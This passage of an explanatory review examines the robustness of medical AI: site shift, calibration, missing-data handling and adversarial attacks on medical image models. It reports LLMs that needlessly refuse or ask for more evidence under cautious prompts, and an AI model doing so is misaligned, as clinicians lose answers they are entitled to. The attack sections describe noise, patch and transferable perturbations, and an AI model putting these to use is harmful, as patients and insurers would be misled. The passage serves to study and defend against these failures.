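| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better at the hospitals that supplied their training data did worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the small differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Good results on several datasets are therefore weak evidence of robustness when the model was trained on data from the same sources.

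A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. A neural network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of robustness to a new site is the change in AUROC, which depends on the baseline used for comparison. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) compares models from three Dutch hospitals. The model built at Amsterdam University Medical Center had an AUROC of 0.765 on its own hospital's patients and 0.692 at Maasstad hospital, a drop of 0.073. But a model built on Maasstad's own patients reached only 0.709 there. So only 0.017 of the drop came from using another hospital's model, and the other 0.056 came from Maasstad's patients being harder to predict.

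Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. Of the patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. Researchers often check this by fitting a line to the log-odds, where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × log-odds of the predicted risk.

The ideal values are α = 0 and β = 1 (*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, 2026). If β is 1 and α is negative, the model overestimates everyone's risk. If β is between 0 and 1, the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients.

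A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still be poorly calibrated. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026), a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy had an AUROC of 0.708 on its development patients and 0.718 on 100 patients elsewhere. Its slope β stayed close to 1, but α was −1.04. If β is taken as 1, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 26%. A doctor who relied on the prediction might withhold radiation that the patient could have tolerated.

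A third measure is the gap between the best and worst subgroup or site. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, a gap of 0.12. The older group had more than half of the sepsis cases. Small groups can make the gap meaningless. Under one definition, Dutta and colleagues counted a single sepsis case among 1,397 obstetric admissions, and the AUROC for that group was 0.04. That one case would make the gap between the best and worst type of admission 0.94.

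### What local refitting can repair

If an imported model performs badly, the hospital can recalibrate it to correct the predicted risks, or refit it to learn new weights from local patients. Standard recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it can't improve the AUROC.

Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that refitting worked well in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*. Their model flags cases of self-harm from the notes that emergency nurses write when patients arrive. Because such cases are rare, they measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flagged notes that are true cases with the share of true cases that the model detects, across all thresholds. Guessing would score below 0.02 on this data, and a perfect model would score 1.

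The model was built on notes from a large Melbourne hospital from 2012 to 2017. It scored 0.84 both on other notes from those years and on notes from the next four years, but 0.78 at a regional hospital 150 kilometres outside the city. Notes there were about twice as long, and self-harm more often involved swallowing medication. Retraining on six years of local notes raised the score to 0.85. This took a lot of expert time, since experts need up to 20 hours to label 1,000 notes, or about 6,300 hours for the regional hospital's full ten years.

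Other models regain less of their lost performance. In *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage* (2025), Kovacheva and colleagues applied one of the models for bleeding after childbirth to 87,662 deliveries. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.60, and local refitting raised it to 0.75. The refitted model is useful, but its AUROC is far below the 0.93 from the original data.

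*Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* (2026) reports no recovery in AUROC for models that predict whether treatment will leave no living tumour behind. One model had an AUROC of 0.78 in an earlier validation and 0.62 in 348 new patients. Recalibration corrected its predicted risks but left the AUROC at 0.62. A model refitted to the new patients with the same six inputs reached 0.60 after correction for overfitting. Either the six inputs predict the outcome poorly in these patients, or the 73 patients who had the outcome were too few to learn from.

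### Why external validation doesn't measure stability

External validation normally uses one version of each patient's record, so it can't show whether a different version would have changed the decision. A model may be stable on every input and still fail at a new site. Stability also didn't ensure consistent performance across subgroups in a model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested on 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes. Changing how the records were encoded flipped only about 4 decisions in 10,000 on average, but the AUROC differed by 0.262 between the best and worst subgroups.

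Conversely, a sepsis model could do well at a new hospital even though converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit would change which patients trigger an alert. The hospital stores temperatures in only one unit, so its validation would not reveal the problem.

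## A COVID-19 detector built to work with missing inputs

Hospitals also differ in which tests they run, so a model built for a fixed set of results will be missing some of them for some patients. In spring 2020 the standard test for COVID-19 was RT-PCR, which took at least two to three hours and needed specialised equipment. In *Deep learning with robustness to missing data*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2021) aimed to predict the RT-PCR result from routine blood tests and a chest X-ray, using whichever of these a hospital had.

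The detector takes up to 28 inputs. Twenty-seven are laboratory results, such as C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation), counts of five kinds of white blood cell, and procalcitonin, which tends to rise in bacterial infections. The other is a score that a separate network computes from the X-ray. That score alone predicted the RT-PCR result with an AUROC of 0.808.

The researchers trained the detector on 640 emergency patients with breathing complaints at one Dutch hospital, 382 of whom tested positive for COVID-19 by RT-PCR. They tested it on 488 patients at another, 291 of whom were positive.

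### One network for any set of inputs

A neural network needs a number in every input position, even when a test result is missing. Çallı and colleagues prepared their network for missing results by hiding some during training. Each input had a 60% chance of being replaced by zero, which left about 11 of the 28 inputs visible on average. They trained the network both to predict the RT-PCR result and to reconstruct the hidden values from the visible ones. Reconstructing values helps it learn how blood tests relate to each other. Only deliberately hidden values counted towards the reconstruction error, because the correct value is unknown for a test that was never done.

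Hiding inputs during training substantially raised the network's AUROC, from 0.763 to 0.843, on held-out patients from the training hospital with many of their results removed. The benefit of reconstruction is less certain. A network trained with hiding but without reconstruction scored 0.838, only 0.005 lower, and chance differences between training runs may well be larger than that. Without hiding, there is nothing to reconstruct, so the two designs should perform alike, but they scored 0.763 and 0.799.

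For the main test, the researchers went through every possible number of available inputs, from 1 to 28. For each number they drew up to 1,000 random combinations, 23,813 in total, and hid everything else. Plotting the AUROC against the number of inputs gives a degradation curve. If A(n) is the AUROC with n inputs, the average height of the curve is

(1/28) × Σ A(n) = 0.857.

They also tried two sets of inputs that a hospital might realistically have. Set A has six inputs that most hospitals in rich countries can obtain, and set B has seven cheap ones suited to a clinic with few resources.

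| Inputs given to the detector | Test patients | AUROC | AUROC when trained on that set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on record | 488 | 0.924 | – |
| Set A | 258 | 0.909 | 0.901 |
| Set B | 474 | 0.919 | 0.912 |

The detector trained on all the inputs did at least as well as detectors trained specially for the smaller sets, so a clinic with only set B wouldn't need to train its own. However, the drop from 0.924 to 0.909 isn't purely the effect of losing inputs, because the rows cover different patients. Set A's row includes only people who had all six results, and 69% of them had COVID-19, compared with 60% of the whole test group.

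### Why a result is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes values more or less likely to be missing. Let m be the pattern of missing values in a patient's record, and let x be the patient's true values, both observed and missing. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* defines three mechanisms by how the probability of m depends on x.

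| Mechanism | Probability of the gaps | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | f(m), whatever the patient's values | The laboratory has a backlog and can't process some samples |
| Missing at random | f(m given the observed values) | Sicker patients get more tests, and the record shows how sick they are |
| Missing not at random | f(m given the observed and missing values) | A doctor expects a normal lactate level and doesn't order the test |

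The lactate example comes from *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025). The name "missing at random" is misleading, since the gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the rest of the record explains it.

A test order, like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis model, often reflects a doctor's worry, so it carries information whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, having had the test was associated with the odds of being alive three years later. Most tests were associated with lower survival, but 22, including some typical of routine check-ups, were associated with higher survival. The time of a test was also linked to survival. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am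 for people who are well, and patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm (93.0%).

The COVID-19 data show how badly a model could go wrong by learning from such patterns. These are the shares of patients who had no procalcitonin result:

| | Training hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with COVID-19 | 55% | 9% |
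| Patients without COVID-19 | 14% | 40% |

A rule that ignored every test result and predicted COVID-19 whenever procalcitonin was missing would have an AUROC of 0.71 at the training hospital but 0.34 at the test hospital, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The relationship between missing results and COVID-19 also reversed between the hospitals for D-dimer, a test related to blood clots.

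Hiding inputs at random probably protected the detector from this trap. In the original training data, a missing procalcitonin result was four times as common among patients with COVID-19 as among the others. If 60% of the remaining results are also hidden at random, it is 1.25 times as common, so relying on missing results would improve the network's predictions much less. This assumes that the network cannot distinguish real gaps from deliberate ones. The AUROC of 0.924 is encouraging because the detector achieved it on records with the test hospital's real gaps.

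Ordering habits can also change within one hospital, sometimes because of the model itself. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from general practitioners' records. Many patients have no cholesterol result because their doctor saw no need for one, so the model learns to associate a missing result with lower risk. Once doctors know that the model uses cholesterol, they may start to order the test for other reasons. A missing result would then no longer indicate the same risk, which is also a distribution shift.

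### Filling, flagging and dropping

The crudest way to handle missing data is to delete every patient with a missing value. The patients who remain tend to be sicker, because sick people have more tests. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that surgical patients with life-threatening illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. Deletion also doesn't help a model handle a new patient who is missing a result.

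Imputation fills a missing value with an estimate. The simplest estimate is the average of the recorded values. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other results. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each missing one, producing several completed datasets; the developer fits the model to each and combines the fitted models into one. All three methods give biased estimates when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. If doctors measure lactate mainly when they expect it to be high, estimates based on the measured patients will tend to be too high for everyone else.

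A missingness indicator is an extra input that is 1 when a result is missing and 0 otherwise. The developer replaces the missing result with a fixed number, such as zero, and the model learns a separate weight for the indicator. This lets the model use the fact that a result is missing, but it works only while a missing result keeps the same meaning. Groenwold demonstrated the danger with 20,000 simulated patients whose one recorded predictor was missing about half the time. It was missing more often in low-risk patients, partly because of a risk factor that the record didn't contain. He then applied the finished models to 20,000 new patients.

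| Gaps when the model is used | AUROC with an indicator | AUROC with multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in development | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| A random half of patients | 0.541 | 0.663 |
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 |

With the original pattern of gaps, the indicator model did better than a model built and used on complete data, which reached only 0.663. The gaps gave the indicator model information about the unrecorded risk factor. When the gaps became random, it was barely better than guessing. With no gaps, it ranked patients as well as the complete-data model, but its predicted risks were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

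The results overstate how well multiple imputation would work in practice. Groenwold's procedure filled in the missing predictor using each patient's outcome, even for the new patients, but a doctor asking for a prediction doesn't yet know the outcome.

Another approach is to build a separate model for every combination of available inputs. With 28 inputs, that would take 2²⁸ models, or about 268 million. Dropping inputs at random during training, as Çallı and colleagues did, is a practical substitute because one network sees many of the combinations. But with more than 20 inputs available, a random forest did better when no inputs were hidden during training. In a hospital with stable test-ordering habits, a network trained with random dropping may also fail to learn from which tests are missing. No method can recover information that only the missing test would have provided.

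### Gaps in the training data and gaps at the bedside

A developer filling a gap in old records has time and can use what happened to the patient afterwards, but a model at the bedside must answer immediately from the current record alone. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, therefore argue that developers should first decide whether doctors will be allowed to leave inputs blank. If every input will be compulsory, multiple imputation is the right way to fill gaps in the development and validation data. If blanks will be allowed, the developer should use the same imputation method in development and validation. Their simulations and an analysis of lung-surgery records showed that common combinations of methods give biased estimates of how well the model will perform.

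Digitale and colleagues tested methods for handling missing values that can run at the bedside, using records of 886 children on ventilators in intensive care. They first filled every gap to make a complete dataset, then removed values under different mechanisms to create 300 incomplete versions. Carrying forward each child's last recorded value worked best overall, and it needs almost no computing. The amount of missing data affected predictions more than the mechanism did.

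This result seems to contradict Groenwold because the two experiments tested different things. Digitale and colleagues removed values in the same way from the training and test data, so their result doesn't show what happens when the mechanism that causes missing values differs between the two. Their setting was also favourable, because intensive-care staff measure many things every few hours, whereas the last cholesterol result in a general practitioner's records may be years old.

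Readers of published studies often can't tell which situation applies. *Overcoming Missing Data*, a systematic review of models that predict heart disease in people with type 2 diabetes, found that 40 of 51 studies reported missing values during development, but only four described the mechanism. *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of models that predict dangerously low blood sugar, found that developers reported how they had handled missing data for only 17 of 45 models.

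### What random deletion leaves out

A degradation curve based on random deletion measures only how well the model performs when inputs go missing by chance. Gaps in real data are often worse, for three reasons.

Related results tend to be missing together. In the test hospital's records, each of the five white-cell counts was missing for 14 patients, almost certainly because one machine produces all five. If a tester removes 14 of the 28 inputs at random, all five counts are removed only 2% of the time. Usually some remain and can substitute for the missing ones.

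Random deletion also makes every gap uninformative. A model that has learned to treat missing procalcitonin as a sign of COVID-19 will do worse at a hospital where it is a sign of the opposite, and random deletion never creates that situation. (It can be too harsh as well. A hospital whose habits never change would get 0.699 from Groenwold's indicator model, not 0.541.)

Finally, a tester can't delete a result that a patient never had. Only 250 of the 488 test patients had all 28 inputs, so the right-hand end of the curve describes patients whose doctors ordered every test.

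Reporting performance by what is missing, as well as by how much, is more informative because an average over random deletions can hide differences between kinds of information. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from written patient cases and asked Llama 3.3, an older open LLM, for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory findings and by 16.6 without imaging, but by only about 7 without symptoms or without the physical examination.

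Çallı and colleagues measured only AUROC, so their results don't show how many patients would have received a different decision with fewer inputs. A high flip rate would be harder to interpret here than after a simple rewording, because some decisions should change when inputs are missing.

### Should the answer stay the same?

Removing a test result isn't a meaning-preserving change. The patient's condition is the same, but the evidence for it is weaker. Let x be all the inputs and x_S the ones that remain. If the gaps themselves carry no information, the correct score is

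P(disease given x_S) = average of P(disease given x) over patients who share x_S.

Suppose a patient's risk of COVID-19 would be 90% with a low procalcitonin result and 30% with a high one, and that both results are equally likely. Without the test, the right score is 60%, the average of the two. A model that still gave 90% after a low result was removed from its input would be stable but overconfident. With a decision threshold of 50%, the patient is classified as positive without the test, but the test has an even chance of reversing that decision, which is a good reason to order it.

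Sometimes a missing result can't change the answer. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases from those where it can, using clinical scores with fixed rules. One is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. Two points or more means high risk. For an incomplete record, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and T the threshold. The answer is certain if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T. Otherwise the right response is "unable to determine".

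A patient with a previous stroke is at high risk whatever their blood pressure, so the answer should stay the same when that reading is missing. But if diabetes is the only known risk factor and only the blood pressure reading is missing, the total could be 1 or 2, so a definite answer would be a guess.

Watanabe and colleagues gave such cases to eight LLMs, each tested only on scores whose rules it could explain correctly. The models were nearly perfect on complete records. With a basic prompt, they recognised only 11% to 64% of the cases where the answer was impossible to determine. Encouraging caution helped, but it could also cause needless refusals. A cautious prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 64% to 86% on the undeterminable cases but lowered it from 81% to 62% on incomplete cases that had a definite answer.

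In 102 of the 125 errors the researchers examined, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item, as imputation does. That assumption is reasonable in a model that reports a probability and has been checked for calibration, but here the model gave a definite answer to a question that the available data left open. The benchmark is stricter than ordinary practice, though, because it requires "unable to determine" even when the value that would change the answer is very unlikely and a doctor might sensibly go ahead.

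Testers who delete information from free text also have to check whether that information was needed to answer. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of users' last messages and reviewed 33 of the shortened conversations. Fourteen were still answerable, so a confident reply to those wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Asking for missing information is better than guessing or refusing, provided the system asks at the right times. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three recent LLMs on 50 synthetic cases, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence in each. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or hand the case to a clinician. At least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 asked for more in half of the cases,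 while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 2%.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's results with and without the option to ask for an item of information before diagnosing or abstaining. Adding the option barely changed the share of wrong diagnoses but lowered the share of correct ones by 13.5 percentage points. When Qwen did ask, it went on to diagnose in 68% of cases if it chose the item itself and 57% if it received a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate when it chose the item.

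## Medical images altered by attackers and by ordinary handling

An image with no missing data can still differ from the one the model would have received on another day. The patient may have moved, a nurse may have held the camera at a different angle, or someone may have deliberately edited the file. Researchers have mostly studied deliberate and accidental changes in separate experiments, and a good result in one kind of experiment is weak evidence of a good result in the other.

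### Three classifiers under attack

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, brought adversarial perturbations to the attention of doctors and policymakers. The experiment behind it first appeared in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018). The researchers built three classifiers modelled on well-known published ones: one to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, one to detect pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in magnified photographs of moles. For all three, they took the same standard neural network, already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

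One attack added faint noise. A program searched for the noise pattern that would most increase the network's error on a given image without changing any pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The altered images looked unchanged to the researchers. The other attack added a visible patch that had been computed in advance to work on any image. Each attack had a "white-box" version, in which the attacker has the classifier itself, and a "black-box" version, in which the attacker has only a separately trained network of the same design. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

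| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The networks' accuracy was 0%, much worse than tossing a coin. Their AUROC was also 0, so every diseased image scored below every healthy one. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%.

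The last row is a control. Its patches came from the real images that the network had classified most confidently, and they did far less harm than the computed ones. On chest X-rays they still lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539, close to guessing, although accuracy fell by less than three points. Accuracy probably held up because few of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so a network that could no longer recognise one was still right most of the time.

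### Accuracy under the worst allowed change

Adversarial robustness has a standard formal definition. Let f(x) be the model's decision on image x and y the right answer. Let δ be a change to the pixels, ‖δ‖ its size, and ε the largest size allowed. Then, for n images,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

For each image, the minimum is 1 only if the model is right under every allowed change. Leaving the image unchanged is allowed, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. A robust accuracy figure means little without ε and the measure of size. Finlayson and colleagues limited the largest change to any single pixel. Another common choice is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest hardly change.

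Researchers can't try every allowed change, so they run an attack and report the model's accuracy under it. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find damaging changes that the first one missed. A model that stays accurate under a weak attack may therefore not be robust at all.

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the model about each copy, and takes the most common answer. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, state the guarantee for medical questions about images. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, then no change with a Euclidean size below

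R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the majority answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 1.28σ. The guarantee covers only the majority answer, not the model's answer to a single image, and Pramana and colleagues note that computing it is expensive for large models.

Many papers report an attack success rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of images that the model classifies wrongly after the change. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those. By this definition the success rate is 70%, which includes the ten images that were wrong from the start. Counting only the images that the model first got right gives 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. Pramana and colleagues count any change of answer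 as a success, whether the original answer was right or wrong, so their success rate is a worst-case flip rate.

The first definition can mislead when a model is already poor. A network that guesses among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time without any attack. Curl and colleagues tested networks trained on everyday photographs, with no training on the medical tasks, so many of the successes they counted may be errors that no attack caused. They also found almost no relation between the success rate and the size of the change (a correlation of 0.01 for one family of networks), and they conclude that the success rate is inadequate on its own. That conclusion is fair, but networks that were wrong before the attack would produce the same pattern. A success rate should be reported with the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

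### Who would alter a medical image?

Finlayson and colleagues thought the main motive would be money. American dermatologists often earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might respond by requiring a classifier to confirm that each mole needs surgery. A dishonest doctor could then add noise to the photographs to get surgery approved. The doctor would do best to choose borderline moles, because no human reviewer could prove that the classifier's answer was wrong.

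A drug company could also have reason to alter the scans that measure whether tumours have shrunk in a trial, and an insurer could add noise to mildly abnormal retinal photographs to avoid paying for eye surgery. Submitting another patient's image would be easier, but an insurer could check it against earlier images, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Adversarial noise leaves those identifying features intact.

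By 2019 the emphasis had moved from images to insurance claims, where doctors already adjust what they submit. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues cite advice from the Endocrine Society not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. The society suggested billing for the component conditions, such as high blood pressure. These codes would be accurate, but choosing them would change the insurer's decision. A doctor might also act out of kindness, adding phrases to the record to get an opioid prescription past an insurer's risk model for a patient who badly needs it.

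The *Science* article acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. It suggested that hospitals store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that investigators could detect later edits. The fingerprint would not help against a patch stuck to the camera lens or a doctor who chose a favourable camera angle.

### One mole, several photographs

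In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their main model did at least as well as dermatologists on three sets of test images. They then checked, without assuming an attacker, whether the model classified the same lesion the same way twice.

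Clinics often photograph a suspicious mole several times in one visit. In images from a remote dermatology service for veterans in San Francisco, 79 lesions had more than one photograph. For 24 of them (30%), the model gave conflicting decisions on different photographs of the same lesion. The decision threshold was a melanoma probability of 20.9%, chosen to match the dermatologists' sensitivity.

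Next, the researchers used software to rotate and mirror the images and to change their brightness and contrast. At least one of these edits changed the decision for 16 of 101 lesions (15.8%) in the same collection. Across all the test collections, the share ranged from 6.5% to 22%. The figures are rough because there were so few lesions. The 30% is compatible with a true share between about 21% and 41%, and the 15.8% with one between about 10% and 24%.

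Most scores barely changed. The median change in predicted probability was 0.014 on the three collections that dermatologists had also judged. But even a small change can alter the decision when a score is close to the threshold. Young and colleagues were surprised by the changes because the training images had included rotated and brightened copies. They suggest that training can cover only some of the infinitely many possible rotations.

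They also averaged the model's scores over several altered copies of each image, and reported that this did not raise the AUROC. Averaging could still make decisions near the threshold more stable without improving the ranking of lesions.

A second photograph of a lesion doesn't always preserve the meaning of the first. It may be blurred or show a detail the first one missed, so a dermatologist might also judge the two differently. Young and colleagues have no comparable figure for dermatologists, who saw only the one or two images that best represented each lesion. Rotating or mirroring a single image is a cleaner test, because a mole's orientation in the photograph doesn't affect its diagnosis.

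### Why one result doesn't predict the other

| | Finlayson and colleagues | Young and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Faint noise or a patch | A repeat photograph, or a simple edit |
| Choice of change | A search for the greatest error | What the clinic took, or a fixed list of edits |
| Measure | Accuracy and AUROC | Share of lesions with conflicting decisions |
| Result on skin images | Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 0% | 30% for repeat photographs, 15.8% for edits |

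Changes chosen by an attacker can shift a model's score much more than random changes of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of N pixel values, every weight has magnitude w, and every value changes by ε. An attacker picks the direction of each change so that all of them push the score the same way, for a total shift of N × w × ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only √N × w × ε, which is smaller by a factor of √N. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so random noise would have to be almost 400 times as strong to shift the score as far.

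Finlayson and colleagues write that adversarial examples are usually explained by the many nearly linear pieces within neural networks, even though the networks are nonlinear overall. They also stress that adversarial noise is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. An accuracy of 0% under attack therefore doesn't predict how well a classifier will perform in a clinic where no one tampers with the images.

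Conversely, a model could have perfect robust accuracy within the limit of a faint-noise attack and still change its diagnosis when someone rotates the photograph by a few degrees. Rotation switches pixels at the edge of the mole from dark brown to the colour of the surrounding skin, which is a far larger change than the noise limit allows. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, tests of faint noise and rotation cover different domains.

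Testers can also search through realistic changes for one that alters the decision. Young and colleagues did this on a small scale when they counted a lesion as inconsistent if any one of their edits changed the decision. Their 15.8% is therefore a worst-case figure over a list of likely changes, and a single edit picked at random must be less likely to flip a decision.

### Are attacks a realistic test?

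Balendran and colleagues object that adversarial examples usually come from the people who develop or validate models, so doctors and patients don't encounter them in real clinical settings. Xian and colleagues object to the distance limit because an image with only a small change may still not resemble anything a scanner would produce. They would rather test common imaging artefacts, chosen by clinical priority, though they accept that the two kinds of test overlap.

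In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson conceded that attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about medical machine learning, and he thought first of problems such as distribution shift. He didn't consider attacks on imaging systems very realistic at the time, because he knew of no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything.

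He nevertheless defended the research on two grounds. The first is that people who would never submit a forged image might still rotate one or choose the most favourable of several photographs. The results from Young and colleagues make this more plausible. If 30% of lesions get conflicting decisions from photographs the clinic has already taken, a doctor who wants a particular answer can often get it by picking the right photograph.

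The second reason is that a worst-case search reveals what a model has failed to learn, whether or not anyone exploits it. Suppose a diagnosis flips at only 4 of 360 one-degree rotations. A tester who tries ten angles at random has about an 11% chance of finding the fault, while a search of all 360 will certainly find it. A nurse who holds the camera at a random angle has only about a 1% chance of triggering the fault, and random sampling can estimate that rate, which a worst-case search does not measure.

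The objection is therefore strong when faint computed noise is used to test everyday reliability. It is much weaker when someone has a reason to influence the result, and it hardly applies when the test searches over angles and lighting that occur in clinics.

### Attacks on newer models

The early results still hold for models without a defence. Pramana and colleagues tested vision-language models, which give text answers to written questions about an image. They used about 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight types of medical image, and their attacks altered only the image.

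| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, no further training | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no further training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on unaltered medical images | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on attacked images as well | 92.8% | 82.3% |

Further training on medical images raised Qwen's accuracy on unaltered images by 17 points but lowered its accuracy under attack by 33 points, to about the level of guessing on four-option questions. A hospital that compared the models only on unaltered images would have picked the one that was easiest to attack.

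The last row is more encouraging because the defence reduced accuracy by less than three points, whereas Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that general defences reduced it substantially. A variant that wrote out its reasoning before answering did slightly better under attack, at 84.5%. However, Pramana and colleagues tested the defended models only against the type of attack used in training, and an attacker could use other types.

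Attackers may not need access to the model they target. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn tissue images into lists of numbers, which a simple classifier then uses to identify the type of tissue. They computed one faint noise pattern using a model called UNI2-h and added it to every image. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine types. The pattern also cut accuracy with Virchow2 from 97% to 26% and with Prov-GigaPath from 96% to 49%, though they had used neither model to compute it.

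This supports Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 concern that attacks would spread easily between medical classifiers because they are built on the same few basic designs. The pattern did less harm on tissue images from a different collection, reducing accuracy by about 20%.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that standard attacks reduced several chest X-ray classifiers to near-chance performance. A new attack based on an image-generating model lowered the AUROC further for all three network designs tested. In one example, two standard attacks made the classifier label an X-ray showing fluid around the lung as "no finding", while the new attack made it report a different disease, "emphysema".

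### Blur, noise and rotation in newer models

Newer models also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them, though the losses vary widely. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines 40 image changes. Twelve are general, such as blur, noise, rotation and file compression. The other 28 imitate faults specific to certain types of imaging, such as streaks from metal implants in CT scans or bubbles in endoscopy. The changes have five levels of severity, set using an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The index is between 0.90 and 0.98 at the mildest level and between 0.50 and 0.59 at the most severe.

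On multiple-choice questions about medical images, MedGemma lost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy when the images were altered, and GPT-4o-mini lost about 6. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another older general-purpose model, had the highest accuracy on unaltered images (67.0%) but lost 36.1 points. That figure may describe only the most severe changes. Cui and colleagues also report that the most damaging changes, two kinds of blur, lowered accuracy by about 8 points, apparently averaged over the five models. If Gemini's average loss were 36.1 points, then even if the other two models had lost nothing, the five models' average over all changes would be at least 9 points, which is more than the average for the most damaging changes.

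Severity also affects what counts as a failure. A model should give the same answer for a slightly blurred X-ray as for a sharp one. But if the blur hides the lesion, the correct output is a request for another image, much as it is sometimes a request for a missing blood test. Accuracy falls at the highest severity partly because the image no longer contains the evidence needed for a diagnosis.

Some of the largest losses came when models had to locate a structure by drawing a box around it. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. Cui and colleagues attribute the losses to LoRA, a light form of further training that the models needed for this task. But the models answered the multiple-choice questions without that training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the task.

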